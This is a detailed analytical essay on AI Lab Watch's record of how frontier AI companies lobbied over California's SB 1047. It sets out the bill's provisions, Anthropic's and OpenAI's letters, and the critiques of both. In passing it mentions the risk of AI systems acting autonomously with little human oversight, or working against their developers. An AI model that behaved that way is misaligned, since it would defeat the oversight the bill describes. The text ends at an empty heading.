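# Zach Stein-Perlman on AI companies' lobbying over SB 1047 and later state AI bills

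## Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and the bill that divided the companies

Zach Stein-Perlman writes about AI strategy and governance. In 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a website and newsletter, to track what the leading AI companies do about safety, and he later tracked their lobbying too. Legislators in California and New York had begun writing bills on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or by acting on its own. The bills applied to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. The ones discussed here are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Stein-Perlman gathered these companies' letters and public statements and judged them, usually unfavourably.

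California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the bills. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, "cautiously supported it", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Stein-Perlman instead lists Anthropic as neutral on the final version.

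### AI Lab Watch and its evidence

The site began as a scorecard. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would reduce extreme risks and scored each company on them from public information. He announced the project on 30 April 2024 in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describing it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He told one commenter that he had first hoped to win public attention, had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it, and had launched largely to find out whether to continue. He calls the scores "largely judgment calls" on the site's home page and adds, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

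His record of the companies' lobbying is on one of the site's resource pages, separate from the scorecard. Those pages have no connection to the scores, as he explained in *AI companies' commitments*, so a company could fight a safety bill without losing a point. He condensed the lobbying page into a post, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, which is his main text on the subject. Its evidence includes letters to officials, positions that companies registered with the legislature, remarks by their policy chiefs, trade associations' membership lists, and money that companies or their executives gave to political campaign groups.

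All of this evidence is public, which limits what it can prove. Stein-Perlman suspects that the companies fight regulation harder in private than in public, but he offers this only as an impression, and readers can't check it. Even the formal record is patchy. AB 2063, a California bill from February 2026, would require the state to post online every position letter submitted through the legislature's portal, starting with the 2027–28 session, according to the California Policy Center's *AB 2063* (2026). This suggests that people couldn't count on finding such letters in 2024.

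It is even harder to infer a company's position from its trade association. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed nine organisations against SB 1047, all of them associations, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. None of the four companies appeared on either side. Stein-Perlman notes that the Computer and Communications Industry Association represents Google and Meta. A member company probably found the association's letter acceptable, but membership does not show whether the company asked for the letter, argued against it or ignored it.

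The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) uses similar material and has the same weakness, since its entry for Google on New York's bill rests on the opposition of an "industry group with ties to Google". Neither tracker comes from a disinterested party. The institute was on the Senate committee's list of SB 1047's supporters, and Stein-Perlman says on his home page that he is worried that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

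Two exchanges under the launch post show how Stein-Perlman handles thin evidence. A commenter argued that Google protects its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but could not find objective, public criteria that would capture it. The same commenter thought OpenAI deserved credit for promising 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that the least it could mean was "quite little". The commenter replied that OpenAI employees described the team's share as large. When Stein-Perlman has only a company's public wording, he judges it by the minimum it commits the company to. This approach is cautious, and it can underrate a company that does more in private than its public statements require.

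### What he asks of companies

On 21 October 2024, three weeks after the veto, Stein-Perlman published a list of requests, *What AI companies should do: Some rough ideas*. Most of it concerns security, testing and the control of AI systems. Only one sentence covers policy. He asks companies to inform policymakers about what AI can do and, once better evidence exists, about the risk of AI systems working against their developers. He also tells them, in the wording AI Lab Watch sent to newsletter readers, "don't get in the way of good policy". In a separate item, he asks companies and their leaders to talk publicly about extreme risks, describe a plausible worst case and state how likely they think it is. He addressed the list to "responsible" companies and thought requests to the others should focus on transparency and on becoming responsible.

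His verdicts suggest that he thinks a company's lobbying should match its professed concern about risk, though he does not say so there or in the September 2025 post. The best evidence is what he writes about Anthropic. He rates its policy recommendations as better for safety than its competitors', "despite not including real regulation", but objects that the company "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". He also singles out a remark by Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, that the greatest risk is America not using AI. The remark counts against Clark only if one expects the leaders of a safety-minded company to name catastrophe first, as requested in the October list.

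A simpler rule explains most of his other verdicts: companies should not obstruct policy that would reduce catastrophic risk, and they should not mislead people about it. He gives no company credit merely for being consistent, as a company would be if it professed no worry about catastrophe and opposed every safety bill. He judges honesty separately, calling OpenAI's letter on SB 53, California's 2025 successor to SB 1047, "wrong/deceitful", a criticism of the letter's content that would stand even if opposing the bill were reasonable.

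The rule's weak point is the word "good", which the October list leaves undefined. Someone who thought SB 1047 was a bad bill could accept the whole list and still lobby against it, so how the rule applies depends largely on what the bill contained.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A company that further trained an existing covered model also came under the bill if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation. When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill in April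 2024, Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored it, wrote that no model of this size yet existed publicly.

The bill targeted "critical harm", a term that covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

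Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut the model down and had to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. The plan had to do the following:

- set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care
- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them
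- describe how the company would test for unreasonable risk, including risk from later modifications by others
- give the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the plan

The company had to publish the SSP, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law. It also had to show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

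The bill also included ways to check compliance. From 2026, the developer would hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The company could not retaliate against employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law.

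The Attorney General could sue for civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, that meant up to about $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. The text listed injunctions, which are court orders to stop or change some conduct, without that condition. Under this wording, the state would have relied mainly on injunctions to act against inadequate precautions before anyone was harmed.

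### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April was in some ways stricter. It had no cost threshold. It required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify a finding of safety under penalty of perjury. It also created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would issue safety standards, review companies' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on violations.

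The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called its requirements "not onerous". The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that to get the bill's exemption for safe models, developers had to prove a model safe before training it, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, which brought every covered model under the bill's duties. It also made outside audits mandatory.

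In August Wiener accepted a larger set of changes. Together, the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the June analysis and the final text show the main ones.

| | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves regulations |
| Standard for the SSP | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
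| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without the perjury clause |
| Incident reports go to | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Compulsory audits start | 2028 | 2026 |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on developers, though the earlier start for audits increased it. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

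Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, though he did not dispute the danger. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reprinted. He objected to using size to decide which models the bill covered. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes his argument that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and for putting strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI was heading, and convened a working group of experts to provide it.

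Senator Wiener's office answered that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The complaint has some merit, because a law that also covered small models would have burdened far more developers, which the bill's dollar threshold was meant to prevent. Wiener added that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments.

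### How California records a position

Organisations state their positions on a bill in letters to the committee that will hear it, and committee staff list the supporters and opponents in their analysis. A position can also be conditional. "Support if amended" means the organisation does not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made certain changes. "Oppose unless amended" means it opposes the bill as written but would drop its opposition if it got the changes it wanted.

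Under its 2026 rules, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition but leaves "support if amended" off its lists. The California State Senate's *Position Letters* (2020) gives the same rule for another committee, which also treated letters of concern as no position. The California Senate Human Services Committee, however, prints neither conditional position. These rules come from other years or other committees than the ones that heard SB 1047, so they are only a guide to custom.

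Neither formula binds the sender. Even if the legislature makes the changes, the Privacy committee assumes that an organisation's last letter still holds until a new one arrives. A company can therefore get most of what it asked for without ever moving to support, and only a later letter or statement will show its final position. On SB 1047, Stein-Perlman records "support if amended" for Anthropic, "oppose unless amended" for Google and "concerns" for Meta. Under the Privacy committee's rules, only Google's name would have appeared on a list.

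## Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 and how to read them

Of the four companies, only Anthropic named changes that would win its support for SB 1047. It listed them in a letter to the legislature in July 2024, got part of what it wanted, and wrote to Governor Newsom in August with its view of the amended bill. Some journalists and supporters of the bill took the August letter as an endorsement, but Stein-Perlman thinks many people misread it.

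### The July letter

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's lead on state and local policy, signed the letter, and its subject line gave Anthropic's position as "support if amended". He told Wicks that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but thought its aims worthy. The company was worried about catastrophes from large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks or the production of biological weapons, and from AI systems acting autonomously in destructive ways. Dempsey wrote that most existing systems could not yet do such harm but that systems in the near future probably could. He also conceded that, in Anthropic's view, private companies lacked "adequate incentives" to deal with these dangers, which strengthens the case for regulation.

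Anthropic's quarrel was with how the bill would create those incentives. At that point a company's SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties if the plan fell short, even if nobody had come to harm. Dempsey wanted to replace most of this pre-harm enforcement with what he called deterrence:

- Any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish an SSP, but the company would decide what went into it.
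- Before any harm, the state could act against a company that had no SSP, did not carry it out or made materially false statements about it. It could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk.
- After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose poor plan had contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

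Dempsey defended the liability rule by contrasting AI with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, he wrote, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not realistically have prevented the misuse. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse to take part, so he argued that the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

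Under Anthropic's plan, California could still have sued a company before any harm occurred if the company ignored its own SSP. But if the company faithfully followed a bad SSP, the state could not have sued before harm unless a catastrophe was imminent.

The company also made many smaller requests. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division. Dempsey wrote that the division's staff would have wide latitude to set standards but would lack firsthand experience of building frontier models. The company wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It also wanted whistleblower protection to cover only direct employees who reported false statements about the SSP or failures to follow it. Dempsey feared that broader protection would encourage spurious reports that leaked trade secrets.

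### What the company got

On 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted on the amended bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about it. Anthropic (2024) now described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill.

| Request in July | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly met: penalties require actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek injunctions over any part of the bill |
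| Make the quality of the SSP count in deciding liability | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but some of its powers went to the state's Government Operations Agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Not met |
| Extend incident reporting from 72 hours to 15 days | Not met |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check the identity of large customers | Not met |
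| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Not mentioned in the August letter |

Amodei judged the bill "substantially improved" and wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. The main benefit, in his view, was that every frontier developer would have to have an SSP and be honest about it. Some companies still had no such plan, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He also welcomed the link between a company's SSP and its liability, which would give companies a reason to write effective plans and study which precautions work.

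Amodei worried most that pre-harm enforcement might return through the audits. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would then check whether a company had taken "reasonable care". He did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". He thought the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

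The August letter described the danger more narrowly than the July one. Amodei wrote of misuse, especially in cyberattacks and biology, and warned that serious cases might be possible in as little as one to three years. He did not mention AI systems acting autonomously, although the bill covered that danger and Dempsey had named it four weeks earlier. Amodei did not explain the omission in the letter, but he may have thought a governor would more readily accept misuse as a concern.

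### Support or neutrality

When the letter appeared, Stein-Perlman wrote in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that "Anthropic sees pros and cons" and that OpenAI opposed the bill. A year later, in *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, he classed Anthropic as neutral on the bill's final version and added in a footnote that many people had taken the letter as "more supportive than it actually is".

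Many readers did see support. THE Journal ran the headline *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and Axios used almost the same words after the veto. Some of the bill's campaigners later said that Anthropic wavered over an early version and came out in support after the legislature acted on the company's feedback. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* was more careful. It listed several well-known people who were "for the bill" but didn't include Anthropic among them, and then quoted the company's view that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

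In July, Dempsey had promised Anthropic's support only if the legislature made all the proposed changes. If it made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not support the bill". By Amodei's account, the legislature had made only some, so the July promise did not apply. In the August letter, Amodei did not write that Anthropic supported the bill or ask Newsom to sign it.

The subject line of the August letter is also evidence against reading it as formal support. Advocacy groups advise people who write to California's governor to put "support" or "oppose" there, because they believe his staff sort letters by position. Anthropic had followed this practice in July, but in August it wrote only "SB 1047 (Wiener)". The company evidently knew how to label a position, so the omission was probably deliberate. It is not a sign of hidden opposition, because Amodei left out "oppose" as well. When Anthropic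 endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it used the word "endorsing" in the headline (Anthropic, 2025).

The company's formal position was therefore neutral, but the letter's argument leans towards the bill. Amodei told Newsom that the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks" and that companies like his could probably bear the cost of complying.

Stein-Perlman's footnote goes on to explain how someone could accept Amodei's assessment and still not want the bill to become law. He argues that if a bill is only slightly better than nothing, the correct response may be to reject it and aim for one with fewer drawbacks, and he notes that the governor did this. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that Anthropic thought the bill was only slightly better than nothing. Amodei wrote that the benefits *likely* outweighed the costs, which tells us how sure he was but not how large he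 thought the difference was.

Waiting also makes sense only if a better law is likely to pass before the harm occurs. Amodei gave Newsom reasons to doubt this, since he thought serious misuse might be one to three years away and feared that Congress would not act in time. California could also have enacted the bill and amended it later. But Amodei warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to regulate catastrophic risk, and that damage would be hard to repair. This is the best argument in the letter for waiting, though he did not use it to recommend a veto.

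Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than Anthropic's concerns. He faulted its focus on large developers, which Amodei had presented as a strength because it spared smaller companies.

### Whether the position was consistent

Many people concerned about AI risk thought that the letters undercut themselves. A commenter called Akash made the argument briefly beneath Stein-Perlman's post on the August letter, writing that he found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's alarm with its objections to pre-harm enforcement and to a state office that could keep watch on the companies. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

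1. AI could soon contribute to a catastrophe, perhaps within one to three years.
2. Companies lack adequate incentives to prevent it, and Congress probably won't act in time.
3. When a danger is this grave, this near and this poorly handled by the market, the state should be able to correct inadequate precautions before anyone is hurt.
4. Anthropic should therefore have defended that power instead of asking the legislature to cut it back.

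Anthropic itself asserted the facts in this argument, but it disputed that the state should judge a company's precautions in advance. Dempsey instead proposed making disasters so costly for the companies responsible that they would take precautions voluntarily.

Critics of the July letter pointed out that this kind of deterrence gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because once a company is bankrupt, further damage costs it nothing more. A company worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage but not for $400 billion. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, face penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. In August, Amodei partly addressed this objection by suggesting that regulators might also work through insurance, since an insurer could charge a careless company more before anything went wrong. But he offered this as one of several possibilities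 for future laws and did not ask for it in SB 1047.

Anthropic's main defence was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its equivalent of an SSP, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the tests and protections the company applies as its models grow more capable. Although senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, applying it to a product launch for the first time exposed many ambiguities. Dempsey argued that a state office writing standards in such a young field might get them wrong and lock the industry into poor practices.

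This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against a power to stop plainly reckless conduct, which does not require a settled view of best practice. Amodei also thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one year, while detailed rules might become appropriate in as little as two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. A state that waited for best practice to mature would still have to build an office to enforce it.

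Another commenter, davekasten, replied to Akash that one could take the risk seriously and still see little value in a state office. He suggested that only the largest companies might have dangerous systems within three years, and that they could contain them. Alternatively, smaller companies might follow close behind, in which case handling the risk would require the Defense Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. He was "very unsure" that he agreed with either possibility and mainly wanted to show that the matter was complicated. His reply is relevant to the Frontier Model Division, but it does much less to explain the objection to injunctions, which the Attorney General could seek without a new office.

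In the same discussion, the commenter aogara praised the August letter as "thoughtful and helpful" and thought Anthropic's concerns were fair. He still wished the company had endorsed the bill, and he suspected that conflicts of interest had influenced its decision. He first wrote that the letter clearly stated Anthropic's key views on AI risk, but after someone objected that it covered only misuse, he agreed that it left out important parts of the company's worldview. Akash also noticed that the letter did not mention misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

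Stein-Perlman did not make the consistency argument in this exchange. Another of his comments could look like a similar charge, but in it he was guessing what someone else had meant by a remark about Anthropic's record. His guesses were the company's position on SB 1047, statements by Amodei and Jack Clark that it was too early for strong regulation, and policy recommendations that left the content of safety plans to the companies.

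Stein-Perlman's own complaint is that Anthropic opposes nearly everything beyond transparency. The August letter doesn't fit this well. In it, Amodei told Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and he also called for "harder incentives". Anthropic made a similar proposal later, in a general case for targeted regulation that asked the US government to require safety plans and reward effective ones. Stein-Perlman thought strong versions of such incentives "would be great", but he wished Anthropic would argue for particular ones instead of hoping the government would work out a good answer. That criticism is easier to defend than the charge that the company wants only transparency.

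### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill or helped it

According to THE Journal, Senator Wiener relied partly on Anthropic's input when he revised the bill. After the amendments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Anthropic in *AI #78*, "You got most of what you wanted. Your move." Amodei estimated that the company got about half of what it wanted.

Critics hold this influence against the company. In the discussions on Stein-Perlman's thread, Joseph Miller counted lobbying against pre-harm enforcement as part of Anthropic's strategy. Another commenter, TsviBT, was shocked that Anthropic had, as he understood it, tried to remove protection for whistleblowers. The July letter supports Miller's claim, with the exceptions already described. TsviBT overstated the case, since Anthropic wanted to keep protection for employees who reported lies about the SSP or breaches of it. But the protection it wanted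 to drop was important, because without it the bill would not have protected an employee who told the state that a model seemed dangerous if the company was following its SSP. The legislature refused the request.

The harshest charge against Anthropic is that it watered the bill down and tried to kill it. A defender of the company called the first claim "complicated" and the second false. He thought Anthropic had tried to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. Dempsey gave the same reason in July, when he blamed much of the opposition on provisions that did little for safety and hoped that removing them would broaden support.

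The letters offer little evidence that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail. A company with that aim would be very unlikely to commit in writing to supporting an amended version, or to tell the governor that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. It is much harder to judge whether Anthropic's changes improved the bill's chances. The bill passed the legislature, but the concessions did not win over the opponents who mattered most. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. One sceptic asked why Anthropic could not have called the bill good as it was, since strong backing from a leading AI company would surely have helped. Nobody knows whether that would have changed Newsom's mind, but Anthropic had little to lose by trying after the August amendments, when it already believed the bill was probably worth having.

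### The claim about private lobbying

The letters may not show everything that Anthropic told officials. Six days after the July letter, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also released in audio as The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), argued that profit pressure shapes AI companies' policy work and that this work deserves closer scrutiny. A commenter on the essay wrote that a few people in Washington and the European Union had described Anthropic and other companies as more firmly against regulation in private than in public. The commenter had tried to get an on-the-record account that named a witness and the meeting and stated what Anthropic had said, but every source declined. Someone else said they had heard similar things.

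In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin accused Anthropic's lobbyists of being not much more open with officials about the risk of human extinction than OpenAI's. He also wrote that the company "for the most part, didn't even support SB-1047", which is fair if support means a formal position. In the replies, a commenter claimed that Anthropic's representatives had argued against requiring safety plans like its own, but would not say at which meeting for fear of exposing a source.

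Without a name, a date or a document, outsiders can't tell whether several people saw the same conduct or repeated the same rumour, though people who pass on what they heard in confidential meetings often have good reasons not to name anyone. The accounts are also vague about what Anthropic opposed. A lobbyist who argued in private against the July version of SB 1047 would only have been repeating what Dempsey wrote to Wicks.

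Some of Anthropic's scepticism was public anyway. At a forum in May 2024, Clark called for tests to keep AI from helping someone do serious harm, but said that beyond this "we can mostly rely on existing regulations and law". *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* also reports that Anthropic had joined TechNet, one of the trade associations that opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic would not oppose the bill itself. Membership is only weak evidence of a company's own view.

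## How OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047

In *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, Stein-Perlman records that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended" and Meta's was only "concerns". He gives no similar wording for OpenAI, whose letter had "OPPOSE" in its subject line and named no changes that would have led the company to drop its opposition. He says trade groups representing major AI companies also opposed the bill. He does not assess their arguments in the post, and the harsh judgements of OpenAI's 2024 letter come from other people.

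### Opposition through trade groups

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents of SB 1047 in April 2024. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19, plus two that would drop their opposition if the bill were amended. Some opponents, such as the California Land Title Association, had no obvious stake in frontier AI. Neither list included OpenAI, Google or Meta.

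A company can easily oppose a bill through an association while saying little itself. The association's lobbyists write the letter and committee staff print the association's name, so the company does not have to defend the argument to reporters, customers or its own employees.

An association can also take a harder line than its members. Meta registered only concerns, but the AI Alliance, which Meta launched with IBM, argued for a veto. Google's formal position implied that amendments could fix the bill, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The coalition made the same claim to Newsom in its *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, posted both documents on its website.

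The groups were also freer than the companies to play down the danger. The Chamber's coalition called the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "speculative". NetChoice, another trade association, called such harms "theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). OpenAI and Google would have struggled to say this themselves, because in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

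None of this proves that the companies asked for the letters or approved the wording. The evidence of indirect lobbying is better for another California bill, on web browser privacy. The Markup (2025) reported that Google took no official position on that bill but organised opposition behind the scenes, and that in 2024 it had used email lists to recruit small businesses against a similar bill. Google had less reason to hide its lobbying on SB 1047, which it opposed openly. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral on the bill but preferred a national law. TechNet and other associations argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that California should wait for the national standards then being prepared.

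### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August, the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

Kwon's most developed argument was about national security. He said that federal agencies, rather than California's Attorney General, should handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Agencies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence services, he argued, have the expertise and can deal with international consequences. He added that few people have the relevant skills, so if states competed for them, every agency would be weaker.

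He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while federal policy would help America lead in setting global standards. He did not name any other state whose rules would conflict with California's. He predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, citing a warning from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

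OpenAI objected to state rules on frontier safety but accepted some other state regulation of AI. Kwon left some issues to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants. That same month, OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content.

Wiener answered the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the SSPs and the new state board, but he objected to a state running the system, not to anything it would require of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute later summarised OpenAI's case as an attack on outside evaluations and incident reporting, neither of which Kwon criticised. But Wiener went too far in taking the lack of criticism as a sign that OpenAI found the core provisions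 reasonable, since OpenAI may have seen no point in discussing details if it thought the wrong government was acting.

On national security, Wiener cited two supporters of the bill: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant defence secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Their support does not show that California has the expertise Kwon thought it lacked, but the bill mainly required developers to test their own models, which takes less state expertise than managing a weapons crisis.

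Wiener's best reply was to the concern that companies would leave California. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving the head office to Texas would not have avoided it. He wrote that the technology industry had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, but none occurred. This reply did not address Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would withhold models from Californians, though doing so would have meant giving up a very large market.

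### The former employees' reply

Two days later, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), they contrasted the company's opposition with Altman's earlier statements. He had said the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us", had asked Congress for government intervention, and had promised that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote. They said OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, and contrasted them with Anthropic's specific requests.

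The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Altman made his best-known plea for regulation to Congress in May 2023, and someone can consistently ask for a federal law and oppose a state one. The promise to support "all regulation" does contradict the letter, but no company could sensibly keep it, since some regulation is bad. A fairer test is whether OpenAI supported any binding federal rule on catastrophic risk.

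Kwon's letter named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, a basis in law; another would widen access to research resources; and the third would fund AI education. As he described them, none would require developers to test models or publish safety plans. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal measures "woefully inadequate" and pointed out that they did nothing to protect whistleblowers.

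Kokotajlo said that in 2022 he saw OpenAI's safety procedures breached when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies. The Markup also noted that the long letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower provisions.

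### Google's and Meta's objections

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. A Reuters explainer, Bensinger's *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (2024), attributes a similar phrase to Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google also argued that the safety rules would burden developers and that state oversight could fragment regulation. These are general complaints, and neither The Markup's account nor the institute's identifies the amendments that would have ended Google's opposition.

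Meta's objections were more specific. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter. Sherman shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). He wrote that industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. He also argued that the bill would make AI "less safe" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory) and would endanger the open-source models that startups and small businesses rely on.

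The last objection was especially important to Meta because it publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further, and Meta can't recall the copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics feared the bill's liability rules would discourage such releases and hurt startups that can't afford to train their own models.

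Part of this worry was out of date by August. The bill by then required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not every downloaded model. The harder problem was responsibility for what other people did with the weights. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone had trained it further with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to bring a new model under the bill. Yet a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested in its guidance to customers that 50 to 100 examples could be enough. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, admitted that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications.

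The final bill kept that threshold but required only reasonable care from developers, which is less than a guarantee. The Chamber's coalition was therefore wrong to suggest that developers would be "automatically liable" for other people's misuse. But reasonable care might still have required Meta to withhold a model's weights if tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed. Supporters of the bill would have considered that the intended result.

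Meta formally expressed only "concerns" about the bill, but its staff doubted that amendments would help. Shortly before the August amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said that Meta was "aligned" with the bill's goals but that it was "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta later declined to discuss the amendments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

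### What the companies had already promised

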